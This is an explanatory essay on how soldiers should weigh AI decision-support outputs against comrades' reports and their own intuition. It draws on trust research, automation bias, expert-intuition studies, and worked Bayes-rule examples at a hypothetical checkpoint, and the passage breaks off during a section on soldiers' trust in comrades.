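# Trust in AI Decision Support and in Human Judgement in Combat

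## Combat decisions, sources of advice and the meaning of trust

Military decision support means giving information and recommendations to the person who must decide, whether a gunner, a medic or a general. For most of history, scouts, comrades, staff officers and intelligence analysts did this work. Part of it now falls to decision-support systems, which are software that gives a person information, a classification or a recommendation and leaves the decision to that person. Such systems are older than the current interest in AI. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) mentions air-defence aids that pick out objects in the sky and programs that calculate an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Those tools follow fixed rules and return the same output for the same input. Newer ones extract statistical patterns from large amounts of data, and their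 users often cannot trace how an input led to an output.

Suppose a gunner is guarding a checkpoint at dusk. A figure walks towards the barrier with something long under one arm, and the gunner has perhaps eight seconds to judge whether the figure is armed. A camera shows the scene on a screen, where software draws a box around the figure and labels it "armed". Over the radio, a comrade on a nearby roof reports a man with a rifle.

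The software computes its label from the same camera picture that the gunner is watching. It can compare that picture with a great many earlier ones, and it does not tire, but if a blanket hides the object from the camera, the software cannot detect it either. Agreement between the label and the gunner's own impression is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two witnesses. The comrade sees the man from another angle, may recognise him as the shepherd who passes every evening, and can answer a question, but he may also be frightened or looking at somebody else. A commander may know that a friendly patrol is due back on that road. An analyst may know what an intercepted call revealed that morning, though that information usually has to reach the gunner before the eight seconds begin. All of these are advisers, a term for any source of a report or recommendation, human or not.

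None of them settles the matter alone. Even when the label is correct, an armed man may be an allied fighter or a policeman, and the law of armed conflict requires the gunner's side to distinguish combatants from civilians. Human advisers also make mistakes. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, expect software to process more information than a commander can, without needing sleep. They contrast this with a record of human mistakes that includes the American airstrike on a hospital in Kunduz in 2015, and they write that such mistakes persist despite large staffs and rigorous procedures.

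### Four levels of decision support

The gunner's software works at the simplest level, labelling objects. It assigns a category, such as person, truck or rifle, to something in a picture or on a radar track. The label is a factual claim that someone can check later by walking up to the object.

Recommending targets is a more demanding task for a system. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes an illustrative case in which analysts ask a system to find and rank targets in an area. The system combines intercepted conversations between enemy commanders, satellite images of concealed vehicles and civilians' social-media posts about unusual movements. It returns a ranked list with a confidence level, sources and an estimate of harm to nearby civilians for each target. The ranking depends on both facts and somebody's view of which targets matter most.

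At the next level the software proposes courses of action. In the same example an analyst picks a target and asks how to strike it, and the system pairs available aircraft or launchers with munitions. The analyst then learns that the target is about to move and asks for options that use only forces already in position. The revised plan uses a weapon with a larger blast radius, so the officers and their legal adviser have to weigh the chance that the target escapes against the added danger to civilians. People can judge such a plan only as better or worse than the alternatives, by a standard they have to supply, because no later inspection can show that it was "true".

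Software can also rank casualties. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) lists prioritising medical care among the tasks of military decision-support systems, along with identifying forces and generating courses of action. When there are more wounded than medics or helicopter places, somebody must decide who is treated or evacuated first. A ranking combines a prediction (this soldier will probably die within the hour without surgery) with a rule about whom to favour, such as those in greatest danger or those treatment would help most. A medic may therefore accept the prediction but object to the rule.

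Real products often span several levels. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe a display that shows an air defender which airborne objects might be threats and which friendly units can intercept them, so it provides both a classification and part of a plan. Their other examples include telling a logistics planner which units will soon run short of ammunition.

### Advice and delegation

An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention once it has been activated, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross definition that Nadibaidze and colleagues use. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who activates one may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. The operator of a remotely operated drone can decide all of these things.

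The checkpoint software is decision support as long as the gun fires only when the gunner fires it. If the software's label fired the gun automatically, the gunner would have delegated the decision. Delegation means letting another person or a system make the decision. The same equipment can be used for decision support or for delegation. According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, Patriot and Aegis, air-defence systems that the United States deployed in the 1980s, could engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically when their operators switched that function on.

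The Pentagon's main directive on autonomy in weapons, 3000.09, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not software that recommends targets. Rosen and Anderson-Samways think this is a mistake because it rests on the assumption that a person who formally authorises a strike has also exercised judgement, even though the software has already shaped the options. International negotiations have also concentrated on weapons. In November 2026 the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave themselves two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, as reported in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

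The line between advice and decision may also be moving. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) starts from the complaint that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. American targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas in current practice a human initiates them. That wording comes from a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which also includes a Pentagon official's assurance that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. Even without any change to the equipment, an officer can delegate decisions that formally remain their own by approving every recommendation unread.

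### Little time, missing information and deception

The gunner's difficulty has three possible sources, which are easy to run together because they often occur at once.

The gunner may not have time to examine the available evidence before having to act. With another minute, the gunner could zoom in, question the comrade or shout a warning. Fast software is most obviously useful here because it can search a picture or a database sooner than a person can, but it can also leave less time for each decision. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that decision-support systems raise the pace and number of decisions and produce recommendations that people struggle to verify independently under time pressure. Whether faster labelling gives the gunner more time to check the evidence depends on how the unit uses the time saved.

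Information may be missing. If the object is under a coat, another vantage point or a delay helps, but processing the camera image faster does not. A system that always produces a label can hide from its user that information is missing. Gaps in the training data cause similar problems. In one of Rosen and Anderson-Samways's examples, a system that learned to favour decisions in line with existing doctrine may perform poorly against an enemy who fights irregularly.

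The third possibility is that the enemy has manipulated the evidence. A fighter hides a rifle in a bundle of firewood, or someone feeds false signals to a sensor. The Lieber Institute's *AI-Enabled Offensive Cyber Operations* lists incomplete data and adversarial data separately among the things that distort the output of military AI, and the distinction matters when judging an adviser by its record. Suppose the software labelled 95 of the last 100 figures correctly. That record is a fair guide to the next figure if that figure resembles the others, but a poor one if an enemy has studied the five failures and is imitating them. The enemy can also deceive people, with a stolen uniform or a false voice on the radio, so a second vantage point protects the gunner only if the enemy has not fooled both.

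### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something important, whether or not it can be supervised. This is the most common definition in research on organisations. The paper distinguishes trust from cooperation, predictability and confidence. An employee may cooperate with a colleague he distrusts because a powerful manager would punish any betrayal. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, but nobody will trust her enough to bring it. The distinction between trust and confidence comes from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who held that a person who never considers that things could go wrong is confident, and that trust requires recognising a risk. By that standard, a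 gunner who has never considered that the display could be wrong does not yet trust it.

Reliance is acting on an adviser's report or recommendation, whatever one feels about the adviser. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), the standard review of trust in machines, distinguishes reliance from trust, which it defines as the attitude that an agent will help one achieve one's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Mayer and colleagues define trust as a willingness, but they also separate it from the act. In Lee and See's account, beliefs lead to attitudes, attitudes to intentions and intentions to behaviour, but workload or lack of time can keep people from acting on their intentions. The gunner may trust the comrade completely and still fire, or hold fire, before the radio message ends, or may distrust the label and act on it because nothing else is available. A questionnaire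 about trust therefore cannot replace a measurement of what people do.

Trustworthiness is a quality of the adviser, whereas trust is held by the person who depends on the adviser. Mayer and colleagues name three grounds on which people judge one another trustworthy. Ability is competence in a particular domain, so an excellent medic may be a poor judge of distances. Benevolence is the extent to which the trusted person wants to do good to the one who trusts, apart from any selfish motive. Integrity is adherence to principles that the one who trusts finds acceptable. A lack of any one can undermine trust even when the other two are present. For example, a mentor who is able and honest but has no attachment to an employee may use a confided mistake for the company's benefit, and a devoted mentor who lacks ability may wreck the employee's career while trying to help. Mayer and colleagues expect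 integrity to matter most early in a relationship, when there is little evidence of benevolence, and benevolence to gain weight as the parties get to know each other. If so, a soldier newly attached to a platoon would judge its members on different evidence than their old comrades do.

Mayer and colleagues wrote about parties that appear to act with a will of their own, so their scheme needs some changes before it can be applied to software. Lee and See replace ability with performance, meaning what the automation does and how reliably it has done it. They match integrity with process, which is how the automation works and whether its methods suit the situation. They match benevolence with purpose, which is why the designers built it and whether the present use falls within their intention. This last pairing is the loosest, because a comrade's good will is directed at the gunner in particular,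 while the designers will never meet the gunner. Moral philosophers dispute whether a machine can be trusted in the full sense. The scheme is useful in practice because it covers more than a score. A record of correct labels in daylight is evidence about performance, but the gunner can tell that the record may not hold at dusk only by knowing something about the process, for example that the software learned from daylight pictures. Lee and See add that trust tends to be fragile when it rests on a single ground and can be quite stable when it rests on several.

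Calibrated reliance means relying on an adviser as much as its accuracy in the present conditions warrants, and no more. Lee and See describe calibration as a match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Trust above that level leads to misuse, and trust below it to disuse. They add two refinements that matter in the field:

- Resolution is how finely trust follows changes in capability. If the software's accuracy falls from 95% to 60% and the crew's trust hardly moves, resolution is poor.
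- Specificity is whether trust attaches to the right function and moment. A crew might rely on the software for vehicles but not for objects in people's hands, and less in a dust storm than in clear air.

A trusting temperament is a separate matter. In a 1993 experiment that Lee and See report, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant, compared with 18.7% for low scorers.

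Calibrating trust to an adviser's accuracy requires knowing both the false-alarm rate and the base rate. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that the adviser wrongly reports as hostile. The base rate is the share of all cases that are hostile. When nearly everyone who approaches the checkpoint is a villager, even a low false-alarm rate can produce many false alarms for each real attacker.

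### Two errors that do not cancel out

Automation bias is relying on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. Kahn and colleagues distinguish two forms. In an error of commission, the user acts on wrong guidance, as when a gunner shoots a man carrying a spade because the system labels him "armed". In an error of omission, the user fails to act because the system gave no alert, as when a gunner never looks at a second figure by the wall because no box appears around it. A review that they cite found more of these errors among people whose automation was consistently accurate than among people whose automation varied in accuracy.

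Algorithm aversion is the rejection of algorithmic advice that is at least as good as the alternative. It receives less attention, and Kahn and colleagues suggest this is partly because people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action. But at a checkpoint, ignoring a correct warning can get the whole crew killed.

Each piece of advice is right or wrong, and the gunner follows or rejects it. A screen without an alert also counts as advice here, because it suggests that there is nothing to see.

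| | The gunner follows it | The gunner rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | Sound reliance | Needless rejection, which algorithm aversion makes more frequent |
| **The advice is wrong** | Mistaken reliance, which automation bias makes more frequent | Sound rejection |

Bias and aversion are patterns across many cases, so one bad outcome does not prove a bias. Someone who follows an adviser that is right 19 times in 20 will sometimes follow it when it is wrong, and may have had no better option. Each row of the table has its own rate.

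A hypothetical example shows how the rates of mistaken reliance and needless rejection can change separately. Of 100 labels, 80 are right and 20 are wrong. A crew follows 72 of the right labels and 12 of the wrong ones, so it makes 8 needless rejections and 12 mistaken acceptances, for a total of 20 errors. After an instructor tells the crew to be more sceptical, it follows only 6 wrong labels but also only 60 right ones. Needless rejections rise to 20, and total errors rise to 26. Another instructor teaches a similar crew to recognise the shadows that the software tends to mistake for rifles. That crew also follows only 6 wrong labels but still follows 72 right ones, so its total falls to 14.

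Kahn and colleagues similarly conclude that the absence of automation bias does not by itself produce aversion. They also hold that high automation bias implies low aversion. This is true if a person relies on software to the same degree in every task, but it may not be true of a crew whose reliance varies with the task. The same crew might accept every label on a vehicle and dismiss every label on a person, making both errors in the same night.

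The table applies equally to the comrade's radio report. A gunner who rejects the software's label still has to rely on either the comrade or their own reading of a dim screen. Rejecting the label is justified only if that source is likely to be more accurate than the software at dusk and at that distance.

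## When following advice is rational with little time and partial information

A gunner with eight seconds cannot list and score every option, and people with long experience of emergencies rarely work that way either. In *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, a study for the US Army, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 American firefighters, with an average of 23 years' experience, about difficult fires and rescues. Each officer first told the whole story. The interviewers then went back over it along a timeline and, wherever he could have acted differently, asked what he had known and why he had acted as he did.

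The 32 incidents contained 156 decision points. The officers estimated that 132 of these decisions took less than a minute. In 127 cases, the officer recognised the situation as a familiar type and knew how to respond to it. The officers compared two or more options in fewer than 12% of cases. They often did not feel they had made a decision at all.

### Recognising a situation and acting on it

Klein and his co-workers built the recognition-primed decision model from these accounts. A commander matches the scene to a type he knows from experience. The match gives him goals, signs to watch for, expectations and an ordered list of usual responses. He takes the first response and, if there is time, imagines carrying it out. If it seems likely to work, he acts on it. Otherwise he adjusts it or moves on to the next one. Because he considers options one at a time, he always has a response ready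 if time runs out.

One commander had to rescue a semi-conscious woman hanging face down from a sign support on a highway overpass. He first thought of the standard harness, which fastens from the front, but imagined turning her over and saw that this would endanger her and his crew. A second type of strap had the same fault, and he could find no simple way of using it differently. He then thought of the belt firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, because it buckles from behind. All this took less than a minute. The belt was too large, and she slipped through it into the arms of another crew on a ladder below. He realised only afterwards that a plain rope around her wrists would have worked. He had quickly recognised an option that looked workable, but it was not the best one.

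Expectations matter as much as responses. Another officer led his crew into a burning house and sprayed what seemed to be the source of the fire. The water had less effect than it should have, and the house was very hot and strangely quiet. Without knowing why, he ordered everybody out, and within a minute the floor collapsed because the fire was in the basement. He credited a sixth sense, but Klein and colleagues infer that he had noticed a mismatch between the scene and the type of fire he thought he was fighting.

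Naval officers appear to decide in a similar way. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) cites an analysis of the two senior decision-makers in a warship's combat information centre. When these officers assessed a situation, 87% of their information exchanges involved matching events to earlier experience. They chose 94% of their actions by recognising a tactic that fitted the rules of engagement.

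These studies describe how experienced people decide, but they do not show how often those people are right, because nobody scored the decisions against a standard. The firefighters were recalling events, some more than five years old, and the researchers often had to suggest the alternatives that an officer might have considered.

### When intuition deserves confidence

Gary Klein admired expert intuition, and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting its failures. They expected to disagree when they wrote a paper together, but Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, settled on two conditions under which a quick judgement deserves confidence:

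- The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, meaning stable links between what a person can observe and what happens next.
- The person must have had a chance to learn those cues, through long practice with rapid and unambiguous feedback.

Nurses in newborn intensive care meet both conditions. Some could detect a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, although at first they could not explain how. People who pick individual shares fail the first condition, because any valid public cue would already have moved the price. Soldiers take advice from both photo interpreters and intelligence analysts, and a 1992 review by Shanteau found real expertise among the interpreters but poor performance among experienced analysts.

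Feeling certain about a judgement does not make it reliable when the two conditions are not met. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure that he could predict their performance. Results from the officers' school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt sure. According to Kahneman and Klein, confidence often depends on how well the pieces of evidence fit together, whatever their quality, so evidence that is both redundant and weak makes people overconfident. A gunner would become overconfident in this way if a label, a radio report and a hunch all came from the same blurred shape.

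The paper describes warfare, like poker, as highly regular but also very uncertain. Good moves raise the chance of success without guaranteeing it, so a soldier can acquire real skill, but whether a particular gunner has done so depends on the feedback he has had. A gunner who has let hundreds of villagers through has learned a good deal about harmless people but little about attackers, and when he turns a suspicious man away, he never learns what the man was carrying. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed to have a gift for predicting typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, and so gave them the disease. A gunner makes a similar mistake if he aims at anyone who looks nervous and takes it as proof of guilt when they run.

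"Conditions for Intuitive Expertise", by Kahneman and Klein, describes it as normal for professionals to be expert in some tasks but not in others that look similar, and neither the expert nor an onlooker can easily tell which are which. A comrade may be excellent at telling a rifle from a spade but no better than chance at judging whether the man with the rifle means to use it.

### The same conditions applied to machine learning

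Software that learns from examples also needs regular patterns to find and accurate outcomes to learn from. Where these exist, it can do well with cues too weak for a person to use. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 comparisons between experts and statistical formulas, most of them in psychology and medicine. The formulas were more accurate in 63 and the experts in 8, with no difference in 65. Kahneman and Klein attribute most of the formulas' advantage to consistency, since people often give different answers to the same case. They also expect algorithms to outperform people in highly predictable settings, where the main source of error is an occasional lapse of attention, as may be true in the sixth uneventful hour of a watch.

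They say this advantage holds only if the designers have the right list of variables, a measurable outcome and a body of similar cases, and if conditions are unlikely to change in ways that make the algorithm obsolete. Several of these requirements may not be met in combat.

Training data may not resemble the battlefield. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, an article in a national-security journal, attributes commercial AI's success to plentiful data and many chances to train, and contrasts this with war, which is rare and confusing. A system trained on photographs taken in one country's summer may be used in another country in winter, where the clothing, farm tools and light are different.

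The cases that matter most are also scarce. If 1 figure in 100 is an attacker, a record of 10,000 approaches contains about 100 attackers, and perhaps only a handful who hid a rifle under a blanket. Designers can add simulated examples, but these include only tricks that somebody thought of. People have the same problem, because few gunners have seen even a handful of attackers.

Deception is harder to deal with, because the enemy chooses what the data will look like. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a conceptual paper on military decision-making, Ogîgău-Neamțiu (2026) points out that statistical learning assumes future data will resemble past data, and that a capable opponent deliberately breaks this assumption. An enemy who knows that software predicts offensives from vehicle movements can drive vehicles around in one place and prepare the attack in another.

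This objection is older than machine learning. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from an advisory panel of the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence programme of the 1980s. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* recounts his argument that the software would have to tell warheads from decoys although nobody could know the characteristics of either before the battle, and the enemy could change some of them on the day. In his experience, military software became reliable because people repaired it while it was in use. Programmers flew by helicopter to warships, and trucks that carried computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls. A missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs, but there is time at a checkpoint that operates for months, provided that somebody records what each figure turned out to be carrying and uses the record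 to correct the software.

Human observers do not always judge better than formulas when someone is trying to deceive them. Detecting malingering, where a patient tries to fool the examiner, was one of the tasks on which formulas beat clinicians by a wide margin. However, malingerers seldom study the formula and share what they learn, as an army would.

### Prediction and judgement

So far "judgement" has had its everyday meaning, which covers both working out what is there and deciding what to do about it. In *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay separate the two. They define prediction as filling in missing information from the information one has, which includes recognising an object that is already there as well as forecasting. Judgement, in their sense, means specifying payoffs, or deciding how good or bad each possible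 outcome would be. A decision also needs data for the prediction and an action to carry out the choice.

Because machine learning makes prediction easier, Goldfarb and Lindsay expect it to make judgement more valuable, much as cheaper bread increases the demand for butter. They sort military tasks by how plentiful the data are and how hard the goal is to specify. Logistics has good data and clear goals, so it suits automation. Intelligence work has plentiful data but requires difficult judgements, so Goldfarb and Lindsay favour people working with machines. Strategy combines sparse data with difficult judgements and remains a human task. They place targeting errors where the goal is clear but the data are poor, and they call this combination an automation risk because a machine may pursue a clear goal on the basis of a bad prediction.

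In these terms, the comrade who reports a rifle is making a prediction, just as the software is. The two conditions for skilled intuition also concern prediction. A test can in principle settle whether a person or a machine predicts better, but not how much worse it is to shoot a villager than to miss an attacker. The argument that only people can weigh such outcomes is therefore not evidence that people see better than machines at dusk.

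The separation is less clear in real equipment, because designers must choose how strong the evidence has to be before the word "armed" appears on the screen. With a lower threshold, the system catches more attackers but also frightens more villagers, so the designers have already weighed the payoffs before the gunner looks at the display. If the gunner's commander would weigh them differently, the threshold is wrong for that checkpoint even when the software works as its makers intended.

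### What one report is worth

The following example is invented, and its round numbers do not measure any real system's performance. It treats every armed person as hostile, ignoring allied fighters and police.

Suppose 10% of the figures who approach the checkpoint are hostile. The software detects 90% of the hostile figures and has a false-alarm rate of 5%. The comrade on the roof detects 80% and has a false-alarm rate of 10%. The software reports that a figure is hostile, and the gunner needs to know how likely that report is to be correct.

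Out of 10,000 figures, 1,000 are hostile and 9,000 are harmless villagers. The software raises an alarm for 900 of the hostile figures and 450 of the villagers, so 67% of its 1,350 alarms are correct. It mislabels only 5% of villagers, but a third of its alarms are for villagers because they outnumber hostile figures nine to one. The comrade reports 800 of the hostile figures and 900 of the villagers as hostile, so a figure he reports as hostile has a 47% probability of being hostile, based on his report alone.

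Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same result for any rates. With *b* for the base rate, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate:

probability of hostility after a hostile report = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

The arithmetic is quicker with odds, which are 1 to 9 that a figure is hostile before any report. A report that the figure is hostile multiplies these odds by *d*/*f*, which is 18 for the software and 8 for the comrade. The software's report alone raises the odds to 18 to 9, or 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. If both advisers report a hostile figure and their errors are independent, the odds become 144 to 9, or 16 to 1, a probability of 94%.

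| Reports on the figure | Hostile, out of 10,000 | Harmless, out of 10,000 | Probability of hostility | Probability if the base rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software reports hostile, comrade not yet heard | 900 | 450 | 67% | 15% |
| Comrade reports hostile, no software | 800 | 900 | 47% | 7% |
| Both report hostile | 720 | 45 | 94% | 59% |
| Software reports hostile, comrade reports harmless | 180 | 405 | 31% | 4% |
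| Software raises no alarm, comrade reports hostile | 80 | 855 | 9% | 1% |

The last column shows how much the base rate matters. On a quiet road where 1 figure in 100 is hostile, only 15% of the software's alarms are correct. With the same error rates, 95% would be correct on a set of test pictures where half the figures are hostile. An accurate test result of "95% of alarms are correct" can therefore greatly overstate how often alarms are correct at the barrier.

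People tend to overlook base rates. The psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 review started the comparison of experts with formulas, blamed clinicians' poor results partly on this neglect. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), a study of reliance on AI when one class of case is much rarer than another, warns that a user's own biases may compound the errors of a biased system.

### When two reports are only one

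The figure of 94% is based on the assumption that the advisers' errors are independent. This means the comrade is no more likely to raise a false alarm about a villager the software has mislabelled than about any other villager, and no more likely to miss an attacker the software has missed than any other attacker. He would then repeat only 45 of the software's 450 false alarms.

If the comrade is watching a tablet that shows the same faulty feed instead of looking at the road, he may repeat all 450 errors. His agreement then adds no information, and the probability stays at 67% even though the gunner has heard the same thing twice. The same happens if the comrade reads the label aloud instead of reporting what he sees himself.

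Most real cases lie between these extremes. A comrade on the roof has his own view of the figure, but he shares the bad light and perhaps a morning briefing about men with rifles under blankets. Suppose he still confirms 720 of the real attackers but also repeats 80 of the false alarms instead of 45. The joint report is then right in 720 cases out of 800, or 90%. A modest overlap in their mistakes has lowered the odds that the report is right from 16 to 1 to 9 to 1.

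Agreement persuades people even when the answer is wrong. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with AI advisers. They abandoned a correct first answer 1.7% of the time after wrong advice, but more than 10% of the time when the AI advisers agreed on the wrong answer. Support for a team's own mistake did more harm. Teams failed to adopt correct AI advice in 3.9% of the cases where it could have helped, but in 64.5% when one AI had confirmed their wrong answer. Crews in real shoot-downs have also confirmed one another's errors.

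Whether judgements are independent therefore depends partly on procedure. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that combining human and AI judgements gives more accurate results when people and software form them separately. For the checkpoint, this suggests that the comrade should report what he sees before he hears the label, and say where he is looking from. The gunner's own impression of the figure is most useful if formed before the box appears on the screen.

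### The stakes and the price of waiting

The gunner's decision depends on the harm each error would cause as well as the 67% probability. Suppose that a wrongful shot causes 9 units of harm, a missed threat causes 1 and a correct choice causes none. If *p* is the probability of hostility, firing has an expected harm of 9(1 − *p*) and holding fire has an expected harm of *p*. Firing is better only when *p* is above 90%.

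The software's alarm alone fails this test, because firing has an expected loss of 3, compared with 0.67 for holding fire. With the same detection rate and 10% base rate, the alarm alone would justify firing only if the software's false-alarm rate were about 1.1% or less. Two independent hostile reports pass the test because they raise the probability that the target is hostile to 94%.

The ratio of 9 to 1 is a judgement in Goldfarb and Lindsay's sense, and no amount of data would produce it. With equal costs, the threshold would be 50%, and the software's alarm would be enough to justify firing. Anyone who fires at 67% is acting as if a wrongful shot were at most twice as bad as a missed threat, even if they object to putting numbers on lives. If a commander sets the ratio in advance, the gunner does not have to set it in eight seconds. Goldfarb and Lindsay add that this works only when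 someone can specify the relevant conditions beforehand. If the potential target turns out to be a child, a rule written for adult fighters no longer reflects what the commander wanted.

The gunner may also be able to wait for the comrade's report. Over the same 1,350 software alarms, always holding fire misses 900 attackers, a loss of 0.67 units per alarm. If the gunner waits and fires only when the comrade also reports a hostile figure, there are 45 wrongful shots, at a loss of 9 units each, and 180 missed attackers, at 1 unit each. The total loss is 585 units, or 0.43 per alarm. Waiting therefore reduces the loss by about 0.23 units per alarm, and is worthwhile only if the delay itself adds less than that.

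While waiting for a comrade's answer, a soldier loses time that could be spent getting behind cover or watching the rest of the road. The soldier does not give up an immediate shot, since the alarm alone would not have justified one. The answer may also come too late. If a hostile figure had a 44% chance of attacking before the comrade replied, waiting would have no benefit.

The benefit of waiting also depends on how independent the two sources are. With 80 shared false alarms instead of 45, the joint report only just reaches the threshold, and waiting gains nothing. Waiting for someone who reads from the same screen can only lose time. A second opinion is worth a delay when it could change the decision and comes from a source likely to be wrong on different occasions from the first.

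### Unknown rates, a moving base rate and an enemy who adapts

Nobody at a real checkpoint has these numbers available. Suppose the software's false-alarm rate of 5% came from a trial in which it mislabelled 5 of 100 harmless figures. A standard 95% confidence interval then runs from about 1.6% to 11%, and across that range the probability that a figure is hostile after an alarm falls from 86% to 47%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1.1%, testers would need to run the software on about 270 harmless figures, in conditions like those at the barrier, without a false alarm. If 5% remains the gunner's best estimate, this uncertainty does not change the best choice for a single figure. It matters for the unit, because a true rate of 11% would apply at every approach until somebody noticed.

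The base rate, meaning the share of figures who are hostile, also changes. With the rates in the example and a threshold of 90%, two independent hostile reports justify a shot only when at least 6% of figures are hostile, and the software's alarm alone is enough only when at least a third are. The base rate on a road may move from one range to the other in a day, after an intercepted call about an attack or when the harvest fills the road with people carrying tools. Commanders and analysts can therefore give useful advice without seeing the figure. An officer who tells the gunner that it is market day implies that a smaller share of the figures is likely to be hostile, so the gunner should be slower to act on the same label.

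An enemy who adapts changes the software's error rates. Suppose that attackers learn which bundles the software mistakes for firewood, and its detection rate falls from 90% to 30%. The probability that a flagged figure is hostile then falls from 67% to 40%, while the probability that an unflagged figure is hostile rises from about 1% to about 8%. The gunner would see only fewer alarms and might think the evening is quiet. Attackers who learn that the gunner always waits to hear from the roof can also use the delay, or attack when nobody is on the roof.

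Ogîgău-Neamțiu distinguishes risk, where people can estimate the probabilities of the outcomes, from uncertainty, where they know neither the probabilities nor the full range of outcomes. The checkpoint arithmetic applies to risk. Under uncertainty, it still shows which unknown quantity would change the decision and by how much, but people can no longer rely on its result to decide what to do.

### Falling back on human judgement

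Many writers conclude that people should take over at this point. Ogîgău-Neamțiu argues that a commander can recognise that the enemy is doing something unprecedented and reason from principles, while software trained to sort tactics into known categories may misclassify the new tactic as an old one. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2021) argue in *Prediction and Judgment* that machine prediction depends on good data and clear judgement, which may be lacking in war, so relying more on AI makes people more important.

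The officer who left the burning house is good evidence for this view. He did not know where the fire was, but he noticed that it was behaving abnormally and chose an action that was safe under several explanations. A classifier with a fixed list of labels would have had no label for "something is wrong here". General-purpose models differ less from the officer, because they can describe a scene in words and point out what is odd about it. However, this ability does not show that they will detect a deliberate trick.

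However, human error rates are also unknown, and uncertainty about the software does not lower them. Ogîgău-Neamțiu's examples of novelty include the German armoured offensives of the Second World War, which surprised opposing commanders who had prepared for a static war. Those commanders were reasoning from principles, but the principles were wrong. Klein and colleagues describe a burning oil tank at a pumping station, a fire on a scale that none of the local fire chiefs had faced. The chiefs' expertise did not carry over, and they made little progress for two days and spent a third planning. They contained the fire after a week, largely because they called in consultants who had fought such fires before.

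People under pressure can also miss the mismatch that they are supposed to be good at noticing. Morrison and colleagues describe simulated missions in which experienced naval teams sometimes kept their first assessment of a threat throughout, whatever new information arrived. The teams confused track 7003 with track 7033, remembered a descending aircraft as climbing and judged one contact by what they knew about a similar one. Kahneman and Klein write that people can't tell whether an intuition is right from how it feels, so a gunner who overrules the software on instinct may not know whether he is acting on years of practice or on a bad guess.

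Overruling advice can also introduce errors, and this risk is greater when the advice is usually right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment with AI advice that was right on 75% of trials, people who overrode the AI were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. This is partly because someone who rejected such advice at random would reject three right answers for every wrong one. Overruling helps only if a person can tell bad advice from good. The experiment's different displays changed how often people followed the AI but did not make them better at telling when it was wrong.

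It therefore makes sense for a gunner who doubts the software to turn to the comrade if the comrade has another angle, knows the people who use the road and reported before hearing the label. That doubt is not a good reason to prefer a glance at the same dim picture. When nobody knows which adviser is more accurate, the gunner can still choose actions that do limited harm if the adviser is wrong. At 9 to 1, that usually means taking cover, shouting a warning and holding fire, whether the software or the comrade raised the alarm.

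## What soldiers say about trusting comrades, commanders and AI

A gunner who turns to the comrade on the roof doesn't know that man's false-alarm rate, but he may have lived beside him for a year, and soldiers usually rely on that sort of evidence. Social scientists have been asking soldiers about trust since the Second World War, first in comrades and later in leaders. Experiments on officers' trust in military AI began only a few years ago.

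### The small group

During the Second World War, the sociologist Samuel Stouffer and a large research staff surveyed American troops for the US Army. The results were published in 1949 as *The American Soldier*. Stouffer's team asked enlisted infantrymen what had mattered most in making them want to keep going in combat. The most common answer, at 39%, was wanting to get the task over with. Group solidarity came second at 14%, ahead of thoughts of home, a sense of duty and ideals. Only 1% named leadership and discipline.

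In 1948 Edward Shils and Morris Janowitz, two sociologists who had worked in Allied wartime intelligence, tried to explain why German units in the west kept fighting when the war was plainly lost. Drawing largely on interrogations of prisoners, they concluded that a soldier kept fighting as long as his squad or platoon held together, gave him protection and affection, and had leaders he could identify with. They thought political belief mattered much less. The historian Omer Bartov later objected that units on the Eastern Front fought on even though losses destroyed such groups faster than men could form them. He attributed this to indoctrination and savage discipline. Prisoners in Allied hands also had good reason to play down any belief in Nazism.

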